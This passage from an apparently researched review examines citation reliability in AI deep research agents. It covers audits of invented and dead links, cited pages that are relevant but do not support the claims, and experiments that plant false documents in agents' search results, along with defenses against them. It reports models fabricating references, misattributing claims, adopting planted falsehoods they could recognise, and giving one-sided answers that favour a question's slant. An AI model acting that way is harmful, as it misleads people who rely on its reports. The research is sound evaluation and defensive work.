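A program can catch most invented links by trying to open them, but someone has to read the paper and check its author list to catch a misattributed method. Misreporting is also likely to go unnoticed for longer, because a reader who clicks the link finds a page that appears to confirm the claim.

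### Invented and dead links

The largest audit of whether cited pages exist and can be accessed is from April 2026. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) requested every linked page automatically and, if a request failed, looked for the address in the Wayback Machine. They classed a dead link as stale if it had an archived copy, meaning that the page had once existed, and as hallucinated, or invented, if it had none.

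The links come from two samples. The first is drawn from stored reports by ten systems on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench. It has 53,090 links according to the abstract, but the ten systems in the results account for only 23,269. The second has 168,021 links from answers by three newer models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to questions written by experts in 32 fields.

The results for the first sample were:

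| System | Links | Dead | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI, deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with search | 2,376 | 7.8–8.5% | 3.0–3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash with search | 4,042 | 5.4–5.9% | 4.6–4.8% |
| Four GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models with search | 1,421 | 5.4–8.8% | 5.4–8.8% |

(The invented links are included in the dead ones.)

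Google's deep research product averaged 113 links per report, about 15 of which had invented addresses. OpenAI's averaged 41, of which one or two were invented.

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often (10.7 percent) than models that do a simple search (4.8 percent). Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the deep research links, so it largely determines the higher figure. OpenAI's agent invented links at a rate of 3.5 percent, lower than the average search model. Because the two agents differ this much, the audit can't establish whether long research processes make invention more likely.

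The dead links were a mix of stale and invented ones, and the mix differed between products. About 65 percent of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research product had once worked, as would be expected if it found pages through a slightly outdated index. None of the dead links from the four GPT models had an archived copy. Those models may have composed addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results, but the researchers couldn't see inside the products to check.

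The rates of invented links that Rao and colleagues report could be somewhat too high or too low. The Wayback Machine doesn't hold every page, so a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as invented. This error raises the invented share, even though Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative lower bounds. Other choices lower the share. For instance, they did not count a link as dead if the site responded that access was forbidden, because publishers and ResearchGate often send that response to automated visitors. An invented address on such a site would therefore not be counted as invented.

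For the second sample, they mainly report dead links, which made up 4.2 percent of links for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5 percent for GPT-5.1 and 9.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates varied by field, from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology, and 17.4 percent of Claude's links on healthcare were dead. These figures may not describe ordinary citations, because the researchers took the links from the search records that the providers return with each answer, and those records can include pages the answer never used. GPT-5.1 had 46 such links per question.

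### A tool for correcting links

Rao and colleagues also built a small program, *urlhealth*, that a model can call while it writes. The program requests a linked page and classifies the link as live, dead with an archived copy, probably invented, or unknown. The model can then replace or remove a bad link and check again.

They tried it with three models on 435 of the expert questions:

| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool |
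|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

This is a large improvement for an 83-line tool that requires no change to the model, but the model has to act on the tool's results. In a preliminary test, the much smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, for as many as 14 rounds, and 7.5 percent of its final links were still bad.

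The remaining rates are probably a little higher than those in the table, because 10 to 20 percent of the links fell into the unknown category. The researchers opened 600 unknown links from the earlier sample in a real browser and found that 11 percent were dead. If the same share held here, another 1 to 2 percent of all links would be dead.

The experiment measured only whether cited pages existed and could be accessed. A model that detects a broken link can replace it with a page that supports the claim or with any live page on the subject. Both would score equally well, but the second would make the error harder to notice. For future systems, Rao and colleagues suggest a stricter rule that lets a model cite only pages it has visited. That would prevent most invented links, but not the Amazon error, where the agent's link was valid.

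### Relevant pages that don't support the claim

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) scored relevance and support separately on the same citations, which makes it possible to measure how much the two differ. It tested 14 models, each acting as a research agent with web search, on queries from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, a collection of hard search questions.

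A program paired each sentence with its links and tried to fetch the pages. A language model then judged whether each page covered the same subject as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. A sentence failed the last check if the page contradicted it, didn't mention the point or left the point uncertain. The researchers call this score factual accuracy, although it measures whether the page supports the sentence, not whether the sentence is true.

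| Model | Page opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

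For every model in the table, almost all links worked and most led to relevant pages, but far fewer led to pages that supported the claims they were cited for. Someone who checked a few links by glancing at the pages would be much too confident in the citations.

Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Sonnet improved slightly from version 4.5 to 4.6, but Claude Opus fell by more than 20 points and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2. A later release may therefore still have the problem.

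The exact percentages are uncertain, though. If a citation stood at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, so the citation could be marked as not supporting sentences it wasn't meant to cover. The relevance judge received each page cut to 5,000 characters, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the support judge did too. If so, facts further down a long page would have counted as missing. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand but give no rate of agreement. They mention 130 queries, but every model's success rate in producing a cited report is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model was tested on about 30.

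These problems affect the scores themselves more than the gap between the relevance and support scores. Even if GPT-5.4's true support rate were 65 percent instead of 48, about a third of its citations wouldn't support their sentences.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times an agent could call its tools. With a limit of 2 calls, the cited pages supported 79 percent of the claims by GPT-5.4 and 80 percent of those by Claude Opus 4.6. With a limit of 150, support fell to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, while access and relevance stayed above 92 percent. The average drop was 42 percentage points, which the researchers report as "42 percent". They attribute it to information overload, in which a model that has read more pages is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong one.

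This explanation is plausible and fits the earlier finding that agents make more errors when they merge several pages, but the test of it is weak. The tables give no sample sizes, and GPT-5.4's 78.6 percent with 2 calls could come from as few as 14 claims. A report based on two searches is also likely to make fewer and simpler claims. A fairer test would keep the claims the same and vary only the number of pages.

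### Support in commercial products

The models in that study worked inside an agent the researchers had set up. *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, instead audited the public websites of commercial tools as they stood on 27 August 2025. It used 303 questions, 168 about debated issues and 135 from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine.

They split each answer into statements and built two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source that the tool listed. In the citation grid, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the support grid, it is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. If $C_{ij}$ and $S_{ij}$ are the cells for statement $i$ and source $j$, then

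$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij} S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}} \qquad \text{citation thoroughness} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij} S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}}$$

Accuracy is close to citation precision. Thoroughness is the share of all possible good citations that the tool gave. This is a demanding standard, because a tool with ten sources that all confirm the same fact would have to cite all ten. The second grid also shows whether any listed source supports a statement.

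| Deep research mode | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements without any support | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| You.com | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |

The paper gives an overall range of 40 to 80 percent for citation accuracy. The deep research modes above fall within that range, but GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored 31.4 percent.

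Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile. The text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3 percent, ten points lower than the figure in the table. Perplexity's citation accuracy was 58 percent, yet 97.5 percent of its relevant statements had no support. Both can be true only if most of its accurate citations were attached to statements that GPT-5, the judge, rated irrelevant to the question. GPT-5's ratings of support correlated only moderately with people's (0.62 over 100 checks). The large gap between GPT-5's deep research mode and the others is probably real, but differences of ten points may not be.

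The last column concerns one-sided answers, which none of the four questions about a citation would reveal. An answer can cite ten real pages that all support its statements and still leave out every source that disagrees. The debate questions were slanted, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and an answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side. Even by this lenient standard, more than half of the answers in every mode in the table were one-sided.

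A one-sided answer can be right when the evidence on a debated question is lopsided. But Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also found that when they asked about the same issue from both directions, GPT-5's deep research mode gave answers supporting whichever side the question favored. At least one of those answers must have left out evidence the tool could find. The deep research modes expressed less certainty than ordinary search. For example, Perplexity's answers were both one-sided and highly confident for 82 percent of debate questions in its search mode, compared with 6 percent in its deep research mode.

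The stock analyses by Haque and colleagues produced another set of support figures. The bank's researchers collected 100 reports by professional analysts on 25 large US companies and had each agent write matching ones. They write that 10 to 20 percent of the agents' claims can't be verified from the citations, but their results cover a much wider range:

| Agent (model) | Supported | Not in the cited source | Link too general, changing or inaccessible |
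|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o3) | 83–86% | 11% | 3–6% |
| Perplexity (Sonar Reasoning) | 76–81% | 17–19% | 2–6% |
| Gemini (2.5 Pro) | 45–70% | 12–17% | 13–43% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 41–53% | 34–46% | 13–14% |

(The ranges cover two report formats, each modeled on a different research firm.)

Only the OpenAI agent fits the 10 to 20 percent range in both formats. The table also shows why it helps to separate access from support. In Gemini's worse format, only 45 percent of its claims were supported, nearly as low as Grok's share. Most of Gemini's failures in that format were links that the checking model couldn't use, such as a general page whose content changes, while Grok's were mainly claims that the cited source didn't contain.

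Human analysts' reports often have no citations, so the researchers had GPT-5.2 search the web for evidence on the analysts' claims instead. For one firm, it confirmed 76 percent of the claims and marked 5 percent as errors, though many of those were matters of rounding or conflicting evidence. The 76 percent doesn't show that analysts are less reliable than OpenAI's agent, because searching the whole web for support is a different test from reading one cited page.

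In *ReportBench*, which uses academic survey topics, the cited page matched the statement in 79 percent of cases for OpenAI's deep research product and 73 percent for Gemini's. Li and colleagues collected the answers in July 2025, when the products ran on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With basic search tools, o3 reached only 31 percent, so the software around a model seems to matter a great deal for citations.

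### Why the figures can't be ranked

These percentages don't reliably show which tool cites best or which audit found the worst problem. In an invented example, a report has 100 citations. Eight of the web addresses never existed, five pages have gone offline and two are behind a paywall, leaving 85 pages that a checker can read. Of those, 77 are relevant and 55 support their claims.

A study that checks whether cited pages exist would report 8 percent missing, and one that checks whether they can be read would report 13 or 15 percent unreadable, depending on how it treats the paywall. A study that checks whether citations support their claims would report that 55 percent do if it counts every citation. If it leaves out unreadable pages, as Narayanan Venkit and colleagues do, it would report 55 out of 85, or 65 percent. Invented links then don't lower a tool's score, because the calculation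 excludes them.

The published figures answer the following questions:

| Question | Study | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Rao and colleagues | Links with neither a working page nor an archived copy | 3–13% |
| Access | Rao and colleagues | Links that fail, leaving out "forbidden" answers | 5–18% |
| Access | Onweller and colleagues | Links that return readable content | 94–100% |
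| Relevance | Onweller and colleagues | Pages on the same subject as the claim | 81–96% |
| Support | Onweller and colleagues | Pages that support the sentence | 39–77% |
| Support | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citations that support the statement, among readable pages | 31–79% |
| Support, existence and access together | Li and colleagues | Cited statements that match their page | 73% and 79% |
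| Support and access together | Haque and colleagues | Claims that the cited source confirms | 41–86% |

(The figures from Onweller and colleagues leave out three open models, and those from Li and colleagues are for the two deep research products.)

The best citation quality score in *DRACO* (2026), 64.6 percent, is well known but doesn't fit any row of the table. *DRACO* is a benchmark from Perplexity with 100 tasks adapted from requests by the company's users. Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, and about five per task concern citations, mainly whether the report cites the right primary sources. The score is the share of points earned on those criteria, which is easy to mistake for the share of citations that are correct. A report could lose points for citing an accurate news article instead of the official document, so the score measures something closer to relevance than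 to support.

*DRACO* also shows how much the choice of model judge can affect such scores. Perplexity's own product came first, with an overall score of 70.5 when Gemini 3 Pro graded the reports. The same reports got 50.4 from GPT-5.2 and 75.5 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top four systems kept their order under all three judges, so rankings within one benchmark may stay the same when a different judge changes the scores.

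Rankings across benchmarks are less stable. Haque and colleagues report that in DeepResearch Bench, Perplexity's deep research product had a citation accuracy of 90 percent and OpenAI's had 78 percent. In the audit of public websites, Perplexity had 58 percent and OpenAI 79 percent, and OpenAI was also ahead in the stock analyses. The products had changed between some of these tests, and the tasks, judges and definitions all differed. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark for professional research, warns that comparisons across benchmarks have to account for settings, model versions and definitions. With this many differences, that is hardly possible after the fact.

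Most of these figures are also dated, because they describe products from 2025. The newest models with separate scores for relevance and support are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three companies have released stronger models since. The newer models may cite better, but the mixed results for Opus and GPT are a reason to test this before assuming it.

### Errors that reached publication

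Authors, editors and reviewers have also missed bad citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an early case, a New York lawyer submitted a brief with court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and the court sanctioned him. Rao and colleagues also summarize several studies of bad citations in academic papers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe examined 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences and found 295 with references to works that don't exist. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28 percent in 2024 to 2.59 percent in 2025. Ansari sorted 100 fabricated references from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Two thirds were entirely made up, and about a quarter referred to real works but had some details wrong.

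Consulting firms have had similar trouble. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, published a report on agentic AI in October 2025 and withdrew it after the company GPTZero examined its 45 citations and reported problems. Reports by PwC, another of the four, faced similar questions in 2026. GPTZero sells tools that detect AI-written text and invented references, so it profits from the attention such cases attract. That is a reason to check its findings, and anyone can at least look up whether a cited work exists.

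In May 2025, the US administration's Make America Healthy Again Commission released a report on children's health. The news outlet NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited didn't exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes said she hadn't written the paper listed under her name. The White House called this a formatting problem and issued a corrected version. The Washington Post also noticed that some web addresses in the references contained a marker that ChatGPT attaches to its citations, much like the internal note numbers that MS-Agent left in its reports.

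The marker is good evidence that someone used ChatGPT for part of the work, but it doesn't show whether the model invented the missing studies while searching, while drafting or while reformatting a list of real ones. Most published reports lack even that evidence, and people also make mistakes in references without using a model. We can therefore learn little from these cases about how a particular model fails. They are much stronger evidence that nobody opened the references before publication, which would have taken an afternoon for a report with 45.

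A survey of researchers in *GhostCite* (2026), which Rao and colleagues also summarize, suggests that references often go unchecked. Although 87 percent of respondents said they always verify references supplied by AI, 42 percent copy reference entries without checking them, and 77 percent of reviewers don't check references thoroughly.

The public cases are also a skewed sample. An outsider can prove within minutes that a study doesn't exist, and that finding is newsworthy. A wrong date attributed to a real government page takes longer to find and is less embarrassing. If published reports resemble the ones in these audits, they misreport sources considerably more often than they invent them.

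## One false document among many sources

A report can pass every citation check and still be wrong, because the pages it cites may themselves be false. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) put false documents among the search results of deep research systems and measured how often the systems adopted the false conclusion in their final reports. Sources on the open web can also conflict because of genuine disagreement, but here the researchers knew which conclusion was wrong because they had made it up.

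### The experiment

Zhu and colleagues chose one false conclusion for each of the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench. A language model then wrote documents that supported each conclusion and differed in their apparent publisher and format. One task is to explain how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecules could be facing in any direction. The false conclusion is that a recent version of the chemistry program Gaussian has a setting that handles this automatically, and that 92 percent of research groups in the field have adopted it.

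The researchers checked all 100 conclusions by hand. They accepted a conclusion as false only if an authoritative source contradicted it or a complete official record showed that the thing it described didn't exist, so a web search that found nothing wasn't enough.

To avoid misleading people, the researchers added the documents only to the material available to the systems they were testing. That caution seems justified. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes a team that published information about an invented disease, which chatbots then presented as real.

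The main tests used two open-source frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models (DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro). DeerFlow has a planner, a researcher and a reporter, and passes on retrieved documents mostly intact. WebThinker splits the task into narrower questions, compresses what it reads and drafts the report section by section. Additional tests used Google's Gemini Deep Research.

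The adoption rate is the share of completed reports that endorse the false conclusion. A report that only mentions, quotes or refutes it doesn't count. DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote the false documents and also judged the reports. Its verdicts matched those of two human annotators on 99.7 percent of 300 reports, which eases concern about its dual role.

### What raises the adoption rate

| What varied | Settings | Adoption rate |
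|---|---|---|
| Number of false documents | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 | 0 / 54.7 / 59.5 / 61.0 / 60.3 / 58.3% |
| When they arrived | start / midway / just before writing | 40.5 / 44.2 / 85.5% |
| Place in the search results | top / mixed / bottom | 66.2 / 65.5 / 64.5% |
| Apparent authority | high / medium / low | 61.0 / 57.7 / 46.2% |
| Format | paper / blog / news / post | 61.0 / 53.0 / 44.0 / 37.5% |

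(Each figure is an average over the six combinations of framework and model. Unless the row says otherwise, there were up to three documents, in the form of papers from prestigious institutions.)

One document put the false conclusion into more than half of the reports, and adding more documents had little further effect. The 0 percent is unsurprising because a system is unlikely to invent the same software setting by chance. It shows that the false conclusion came from the documents, but the reports may still have contained other errors.

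A system also has to retrieve a false document before it can adopt the document's conclusion. With three false documents available, the six combinations retrieved at least one on 549 of 600 tasks, and two thirds of those reports (366) adopted the false conclusion.

Timing made the largest difference. The researchers put the documents in the first set of search results, let them turn up in later searches, or added them to the end of the last set before the system wrote its report. Adding them at the end roughly doubled the adoption rate.

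A system has more chances to lose a false document that arrives early. WebThinker adopted only 27.7 percent of the false conclusions it encountered at the start, compared with 53.3 percent for DeerFlow. When the false documents arrived last, WebThinker adopted 87.7 percent and DeerFlow 83.3 percent. WebThinker therefore probably did better with early documents because it lost or replaced the false material along the way, and much less because it judged the material false. True details can also be lost between steps in this way.

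This seems to conflict with Zhan and colleagues' finding that research agents rely mostly on their first searches and neglect better pages found later. The results may differ because the false documents answer the whole question directly, while an ordinary page found late may only add a detail.

A document's position among the ten search results hardly mattered. In an earlier experiment, described in *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) placed one false article at the top of the first search results in an artificial web. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent, although it could access true articles and keep searching for up to 100 rounds. They describe this as a danger of manipulated rankings. The results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that a false page doesn't need the top position, although it still has to appear in the search results.

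The way a document looked mattered more. All the documents for a task made the same claims, but those that looked like papers were much more persuasive than social media posts. Length may explain part of the gap, because a paper has room for methods and figures, while a post has only a few lines. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a relevant false passage lowered a single model's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, and that the passage's rhetorical style made little difference. Both results could be right if models respond to the kind of source a text seems to come from and largely ignore its tone.

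Gemini's adoption rate rose from 27 percent with one document to 54 percent with three, and then stayed about the same. It may have treated the extra documents as confirmation, although they all repeated the same made-up claim. *LaunderBench* (2026), a test of whether research agents notice such copying, calls this a failure of provenance. Gemini was also more sensitive to authority, and its rate was only 8 percent when the documents came from low-authority sources.

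The Gemini figures aren't directly comparable with the others. Outsiders can't alter Gemini's search results, so the researchers supplied the documents as local sources and left its web search on. A system has some reason to trust material that its user provides, so the rate might be lower for pages it finds by itself.

### Recognizing a falsehood and using it anyway

Before using the documents, Zhu and colleagues had five models with web search judge each one. All five models judged all 5,933 documents in the final collection to be false. Three of the five later ran DeerFlow and WebThinker. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, for instance, rejected all the documents when asked about them directly, but in the default setup it endorsed their conclusions in 60 to 65 percent of its reports.

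The researchers kept a document only if all five models judged it false, so the unanimous verdict doesn't show how often models recognize false documents in general. The collection probably leaves out subtler falsehoods. If anything, this makes the adoption rate more worrying, because the models could detect the falsehoods they adopted.

Part of the explanation is probably that the two tasks are so different. A verifier has to decide whether one document's central claim is true, while a research agent has to read many pages and write a report, normally without being asked to doubt any particular page.

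An agent may also stop looking once it has an answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 questions whose answers an agent must piece together from business records. In one, the agent must find the supplier that had a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single record names that supplier. The researchers added a false summary that names the wrong one, but left the records available.

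GPT-5.4 answered 81.7 percent of the questions correctly without the false summaries and 15.7 percent with them. Accuracy fell by 70 to 88 percentage points for three other models that did well without the summaries. In the GPT-5.4 run that the researchers analyzed in detail, the average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5 when a false summary was present. The agent retrieved a complete chain of records for 16 percent of the questions, down from 45 percent.

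The same model answered 91 of 100 questions correctly when it was given all the records together with the false summary, compared with 12 when it had to find the records itself. It could evidently resolve most of the conflicts when it had the evidence.

The test is harsh because the false answer is stated outright, while the agent has to work out the true one from a chain of records. When the researchers replaced one chain with a report that stated the correct answer, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63. In two of the three failed sessions that the researchers read closely, the agent gave the false answer after its searches had already returned records that refuted it, so stopping the search early doesn't fully explain the failures.

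### How a suggested answer takes hold

Those two sessions resemble a pattern that Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied on much simpler problems. They ran more than ten million trials with twelve open models of up to 70 billion parameters. The problems covered eight areas, including arithmetic, logic, physics and genetics. For each problem, they measured three things in separate trials:

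- whether the model could solve it alone
- whether the model could judge a proposed answer
- whether the model used that answer when a tool or a user supplied it

In one example, the problem is 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator reports 137. The model already considers some answers more likely than others before it sees the report. Kawada and Kellis describe what happens next with a formula, given here in simplified notation:

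$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = w\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + t$$

Here $v$ is the suggested answer and $y$ is any other answer. The model's probabilities are $q$ before the suggestion and $p$ after it. The term $t$ is how much the suggestion itself favors $v over $y$, and $w$ is the weight on the model's earlier probabilities. An ideal reasoner would use $w = 1$ and add the new evidence. In the arithmetic tests, $w$ was between 0.20 and 0.65. If a model initially considers 127 ten times as likely as 137, then $w = 0.4$ reduces that ratio to $10^{0.4}$, or about 2.5, before the effect of the calculator's suggestion is added.

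A model is still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it already leans toward that answer. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer in 65 percent of trials, but comparable wrong answers in 6 percent. For the two largest Llama models, the corresponding figures were 99 percent and about 65 percent. A tool that makes the same mistakes as the model is therefore especially likely to mislead it.

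Three other results from the arithmetic tests resemble what Zhu and colleagues found in reports. Models adopted a wrong number more often when a user wrote that a calculator had shown it than when the user wrote only that they believed it. A second message that agreed with the first had less additional effect than the first. Later messages also influenced the models more than earlier ones. The similarity is suggestive, but a single number in a prompt is very different from a document in a research session.

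Models can adopt answers that they have already rejected. In the logic problems, the model has to set a list of variables to true or false so that every condition holds. Checking a proposed solution is easy, because the model can go through the conditions one by one, but finding a solution is hard. When Kawada and Kellis showed the models invalid solutions and gave them room to work through them, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90 percent. Yet when a user or tool supplied the solutions that a model had rejected, the model adopted 93 to 100 percent of them, and Qwen3-32B adopted all of them after rejecting every invalid solution it was shown.

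The rejection and the adoption happened in separate trials, so the model's own verdict wasn't in its context when it answered. The high rejection rates may also overstate the models' ability, since every solution in that check was invalid and a model that always said "invalid" would have scored 100 percent. In a fairer check, on individual conditions, eleven models had a balanced accuracy of 67 to 100 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Most of them could therefore tell valid from invalid to some degree. But a model that can't solve the problem may still adopt the suggestion because it has no better answer.

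The pattern was weaker in physics and biology. Where a model's checking was good enough to measure, it adopted 42 to 99 percent of the wrong answers it had rejected. Rejection made a clear difference only for the problem type easiest to check, which involved matching two strands of DNA.

The researchers also examined the internal activity of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, to see whether the result of a check can be present without affecting the answer. In the arithmetic example, a quick check is whether the suggested number ends in the right digit. The researchers could read the result of this check from both models' internal activity. When they artificially strengthened that signal, Gemma's answers changed but Llama's didn't. So a model's internal activity can contain evidence that an answer is wrong without much influence on what the model writes.

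It isn't clear how much of this applies to research agents. In the physics and biology problems, ten of the twelve models typically wrote 33 tokens (word fragments) or fewer before answering, although they could have used 4,096. Research agents usually do more work than that before they write. Gemma-4-31B was the main exception among the models tested. On some of these problems, it adopted 93 percent of the wrong answers when it had to reply briefly, but 21 percent in the third of trials in which it worked longest.

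No system reached any of the false conclusions without the documents, so a leaning toward those conclusions also can't explain much of the adoption that Zhu and colleagues measured. The more relevant finding is that a model can adopt a suggested answer even when it is able to reject that answer.

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, offers an explanation that may fit the catalyst example better. He added unsupported statements to word problems that lacked a necessary fact. When the statement was irrelevant, such as a person's birthplace, the models usually replied that they couldn't calculate the total. When it supplied an invented price, they flagged the problem 8 to 30 percentage points less often and were more likely to calculate an answer. Perhaps models check for missing information and are less likely to object once something fills the gap. A nonexistent setting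 that solves the user's exact problem would fill such a gap.

That evidence is also limited because the four models were small and accepting a premise in a user's question is often reasonable. A research system has less reason to accept claims from the pages it finds, because the user hasn't vouched for those pages.

### Two defenses, alone and together

Zhu and colleagues tried two defenses on DeerFlow. The first is an instruction, added to the user's question, to treat what the system finds as unverified and to base conclusions only on primary sources or on reliable sources that don't seem to repeat each other. The second is an agent that reviews the finished report. It picks out the important claims, searches for evidence on each one, and then keeps, corrects, qualifies or removes it.

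| Defense | Adoption rate across the three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before research | 37–57% |
| Review after research | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Both defenses helped, but how much depended heavily on the model. Combining them worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. With Intern-S1-Pro, adoption was 62 percent under the combination, worse than with the instruction alone (57 percent) or the review alone (58 percent). With 100 tasks per condition, a difference of four or five points could easily be chance. Even a ten-point gap between DeerFlow and WebThinker in the same study narrowly missed statistical significance. It is safer to conclude that adding the second defense didn't help Intern-S1-Pro.

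The researchers measured the defenses only by how often systems adopted the false claim. A system that leaves out every claim resting on a single source would score well, but would also lose true findings that only one page reports. The researchers didn't measure what else disappeared from the reports, so it is hard to tell how much true information was lost to get the 15 percent result.

More specific instructions can work better. In *DRNOISE*, a general request to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Instructions that distinguished summaries from the underlying records raised it to 64 or 67. The researchers wrote those instructions knowing what kind of false document the model would encounter, which a developer usually won't know.

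The reviewing agent has a more basic problem, because it uses the same model as the original system and searches the same pool, including the false documents. If it looks for evidence about the Gaussian setting, the pages that discuss the setting most directly are likely to be the false ones. It may then mark the claim as supported by the same document that introduced it. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is why the combined defense did poorly with Intern-S1-Pro, although they didn't test the explanation separately.

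The defense would have looked better if the reviewer had been given a pool free of false documents, but nobody can provide a version of the open web without them. A more practical rule would be to ignore the pages the report already cites and any that seem to copy them, and to look for a source that would have to mention what the report describes if it existed. For a new setting in Gaussian, that source would be the program's own documentation.

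## Sources that disagree: web answers and biomedical studies

When someone plants a false document, a model should leave out that document's conclusion. Ordinary sources disagree for many other reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. For example, a model should use a newer count of countries over an older one, but it shouldn't favor one view of human nature over another just because it is more recent.

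In an early test, *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) collected 253 contradictions that Wikipedia editors had flagged and found that models often failed to identify or handle them.

### Five ways that sources can relate

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, sort the results of a web search into five types and describe a good answer for each:

| Type | Example | Good answer |
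|---|---|---|
| No conflict | One page dates the Titanic's departure to 10 April 1912, another to April 1912 | One direct answer, with no invented doubt |
| Complementary information | Whether public transportation is faster than driving depends on the city | A combination of the partial answers, not framed as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Pages disagree on whether fasting benefits people with diabetes | A neutral summary of each side |
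| Outdated information | Pages give 35, 37 or 38 as the number of countries that recognize same-sex marriage | The latest figure, perhaps with a note about older ones |
| Misinformation | One page gives the date of a TV season's last episode as its release date | The correct date, without the wrong one |

A person could accept several complementary answers at once, but not conflicting ones. Short excerpts can make complementary answers look contradictory. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", search snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the release of the first cars. Cattan and colleagues therefore used longer passages. A research agent that passes on only a date and a link could create the same false conflict for the agent that receives its notes.

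The researchers collected 458 questions from datasets known to produce conflicts and took about nine Google results for each. Two annotators labeled each case separately and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result. The annotators found no conflict in 161 cases, complementary information in 115, conflicting opinions or findings in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in only 5. These proportions don't describe ordinary searches, because the researchers chose the questions. Five cases are too few to measure how models handle misinformation, so the experiments with planted documents are better evidence for that.

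Five models from 2024 and 2025 identified the type of conflict correctly in 53 to 65 percent of cases. When the researchers asked only for an answer with citations, 59 to 68 percent of the answers suited the type of conflict. Yet the search results supported more than 90 percent of the factual sentences in those answers. An answer can therefore score well on a test of support while misrepresenting how its sources relate.

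The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on show where the problem lies:

| Type | Plain request | Model labels the conflict first | Researchers supply the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

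(The figures are the share of answers that suit the type, according to a model judge that matched human verdicts in 89 percent of 100 checks.)

The researchers read 40 of the unsuitable answers and found that the model often hedged when there was one right answer, and often gave or favored one side when opinions differed. Telling it to hedge more, or less, would fix some of these errors and worsen others. Labeling the conflict first doubled the success rate on questions where opinions differed. The success rate fell slightly on questions without a conflict, but the drop amounts to about six questions, so it could be chance.

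### A score for ignored disagreement

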